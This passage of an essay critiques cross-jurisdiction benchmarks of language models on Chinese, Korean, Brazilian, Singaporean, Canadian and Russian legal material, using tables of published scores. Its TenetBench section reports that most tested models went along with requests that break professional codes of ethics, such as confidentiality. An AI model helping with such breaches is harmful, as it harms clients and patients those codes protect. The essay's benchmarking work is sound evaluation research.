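| Jurisdiction | Korean legal questions, with English translations | The language | 69.7 (F1) and 34.9 (word overlap) | PARSER, a method for such questions: 46.2 and 40.7 |

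Lu and colleagues conclude that their system generalizes well in all three settings. On reading comprehension, it came second among eight models but scored less than half as high as the top model.

The English result may reflect the style of the answers more than knowledge of the law. Its measure, BERTScore, compares the meaning of the words in an answer with the meaning of those in a reference answer. GPT-4o scored 73.2 on the Chinese consultations and only 57.9 on the English questions. It is unlikely to have known the English material that much less well, and its answers probably differed from the reference answers in length or wording. JurisMA's advantage could come partly from a style closer to that of the reference answers.

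On the Korean questions, JurisMA ranked first by F1 and second by word overlap. F1 seems to measure which provisions a system found, because methods that didn't search for provisions have no F1 score. If so, JurisMA was better than PARSER at finding the law but worse at wording the answer. The published instructions for JurisMA's search component specify Chinese law, so the researchers presumably adapted the system for Korea. In that case, the system had access to Korean law during the test. That is a sensible way to deploy it, but the results don't show that knowledge of Chinese law carried over.

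A cleaner design would ask the same questions about Korean law in Korean and in a checked translation, then ask about Chinese law in the same two languages and answer format. Comparing the four scores would separate the effect of language from that of jurisdiction.

### Privacy law in Brazil, Singapore and Canada

Companies that sell one phone app in several countries have to comply with each country's privacy law. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?*, Zhang, Ran and Tang (2025) tested how well six models could identify which articles of these laws an app's code violated. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are outdated.

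In one task, the model received a pointer to a file, a component or a line of code, with a little context, and had to rank the articles that the code violated. In the other, it received a fixed snippet of code and had to list every article that the snippet violated. For each task, the researchers combined six measures into a score from 0 to 1. The spread in this table is the difference between a model's best and worst scores across the three laws.

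| Model | Brazil, snippets | Singapore, snippets | Canada, snippets | Spread, snippets | Spread, pointers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| o1 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

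GPT-4o ranked first of the six models on Brazilian law but fifth on Singaporean law, so a company that needs a model for Singaporean law could choose badly if it relied on the Brazilian results.

Zhang and colleagues argue that differences between jurisdictions shrink when the model receives a fixed snippet. They cite a narrower range of scores between models, but that doesn't measure differences between laws. The table does support their claim for every model except GPT-4o, and the average spread between jurisdictions fell from 0.09 to 0.05. Part of a law's apparent difficulty may therefore have come from having to identify the relevant code. However, the two tasks use different measures, so their spreads aren't strictly comparable.

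Even in the snippet task, the tests for the three countries differed in more than the law. There were 208 snippets for Brazil, 239 for Singapore and 393 for Canada, and each law had its own prompt and list of articles to choose from. A better test would have lawyers from all three countries label the same snippets.

### Drug labels: the same medicine in different documents

Regulators in different countries require different information on a medicine's label, even though its effects are the same. *A comparison of the labeling of antineoplastic and supportive medicines* examined the labels of 33 cancer and supportive medicines in China, Japan and the United States. The Chinese labels averaged 8,903 words of safety information, compared with 5,304 in the United States and 4,829 in Japan. Adverse reactions took up 23.1% of the Chinese labels and 13.9% of the Japanese ones.

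*Overdosage Section in US and EU Labeling* examined labels that mention trials of doses above the approved one. It found that 13 of 26 US labels listed the adverse reactions from those trials, but only 7 of 34 EU labels did. This difference could mislead a system that extracts safety information.

Neither study tested a language model, but both suggest what a test should check. Suppose a system learns from US labels to report the reactions seen at high doses. On an EU label that leaves them out, it might take reactions from another section or report that there were none. An evaluator should therefore score the system separately on labels with and without this information, as with discharge summaries that don't mention a medicine. Using US and EU labels for the same medicines would also keep differences between drugs from being mistaken for differences between regulators.

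### Can scores from different legal systems share a scale?

*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models help professionals such as notaries and doctors break their own codes of ethics. It uses 3,433 requests that each conflict with a clause in one of 15 Russian codes. *TenetBench* also applies its method to two English-language codes from other jurisdictions, but it doesn't compare the results, because tests built from different legal systems "do not measure on one scale". By the same reasoning, a model that scores 85% on a test of German law and 75% on a test of Austrian law is not necessarily 10 points worse on Austrian law.

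Their Russian results show why. Across 14 versions of models, 61.1% of answers avoided a conflict when the clause protected confidential information, compared with 27.9% for all other clauses. About 15% of the tested requests concerned confidentiality, so the overall figure was 32.9%. If half of the requests from another country's codes concerned confidentiality, the same models would score

$$0.5 \times 61.1\% + 0.5 \times 27.9\% = 44.5\%$$

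without behaving any better on either kind of clause. Reweighting the results could correct for this difference in mix, but not for clauses that are stricter or vaguer in one country.

The testing software can also malfunction on foreign texts. When Anichkov and colleagues moved their method from Russian to English, they found 12 faults in which a step silently continued to use Russian or failed to track the language. For example, one check searched English text for banned Russian words, found none and reported a pass.

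A score from a locally adapted model answers part of their objection. Both systems take the same test, so the target drop doesn't require a scale shared between countries. But it depends heavily on the local model. Anichkov and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B along with two versions that other developers had adapted to Russian:

| Model | Answers without a conflict | Target drop for Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
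| Qwen3-32B | 0.154 | – |
| T-pro-it 2.1 | 0.258 | 0.104 |
| RuadaptQwen3-32B | 0.136 | −0.018 |

Qwen3-32B appears to lose 10 points because it is foreign when compared with one local model, but none when compared with the other. Neither local model is an ideal reference, because developers adapted both to Russian rather than to the ethics codes. Local models are also a poor guide to the best score available, since Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.849, far above every model built for Russian.

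Local experts can provide another baseline by answering the same questions. Suppose the model scored 85% in Germany, where local lawyers scored 92%, and 75% in Austria, where local lawyers scored 78%. It would be 7 points behind the lawyers in Germany but only 3 points behind in Austria, although its raw score is lower there. This comparison assumes that the two groups of lawyers are equally skilled and had the same time and materials.

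Experts also disagree about whether an answer breaks a clause. In TenetBench, three specialists judged the models' answers, and all three agreed on 75% of them. Agreement between pairs ranged from 0.731 to 0.840 on a scale similar to kappa. The specialists didn't write answers of their own, so the study has no expert score to compare with the models'.

Anichkov and colleagues are right to keep the raw scores separate, because neither reference puts two legal systems on a single scale. An Austrian law firm can decide whether to use a German AI system without such a scale, by comparing the system's score on Austrian questions with a pass mark and with the alternatives' scores on the same questions. Local lawyers need to check the official answers first. Lu and colleagues reviewed 500 reference answers in a widely used Chinese legal benchmark and found legal or factual errors in 340.
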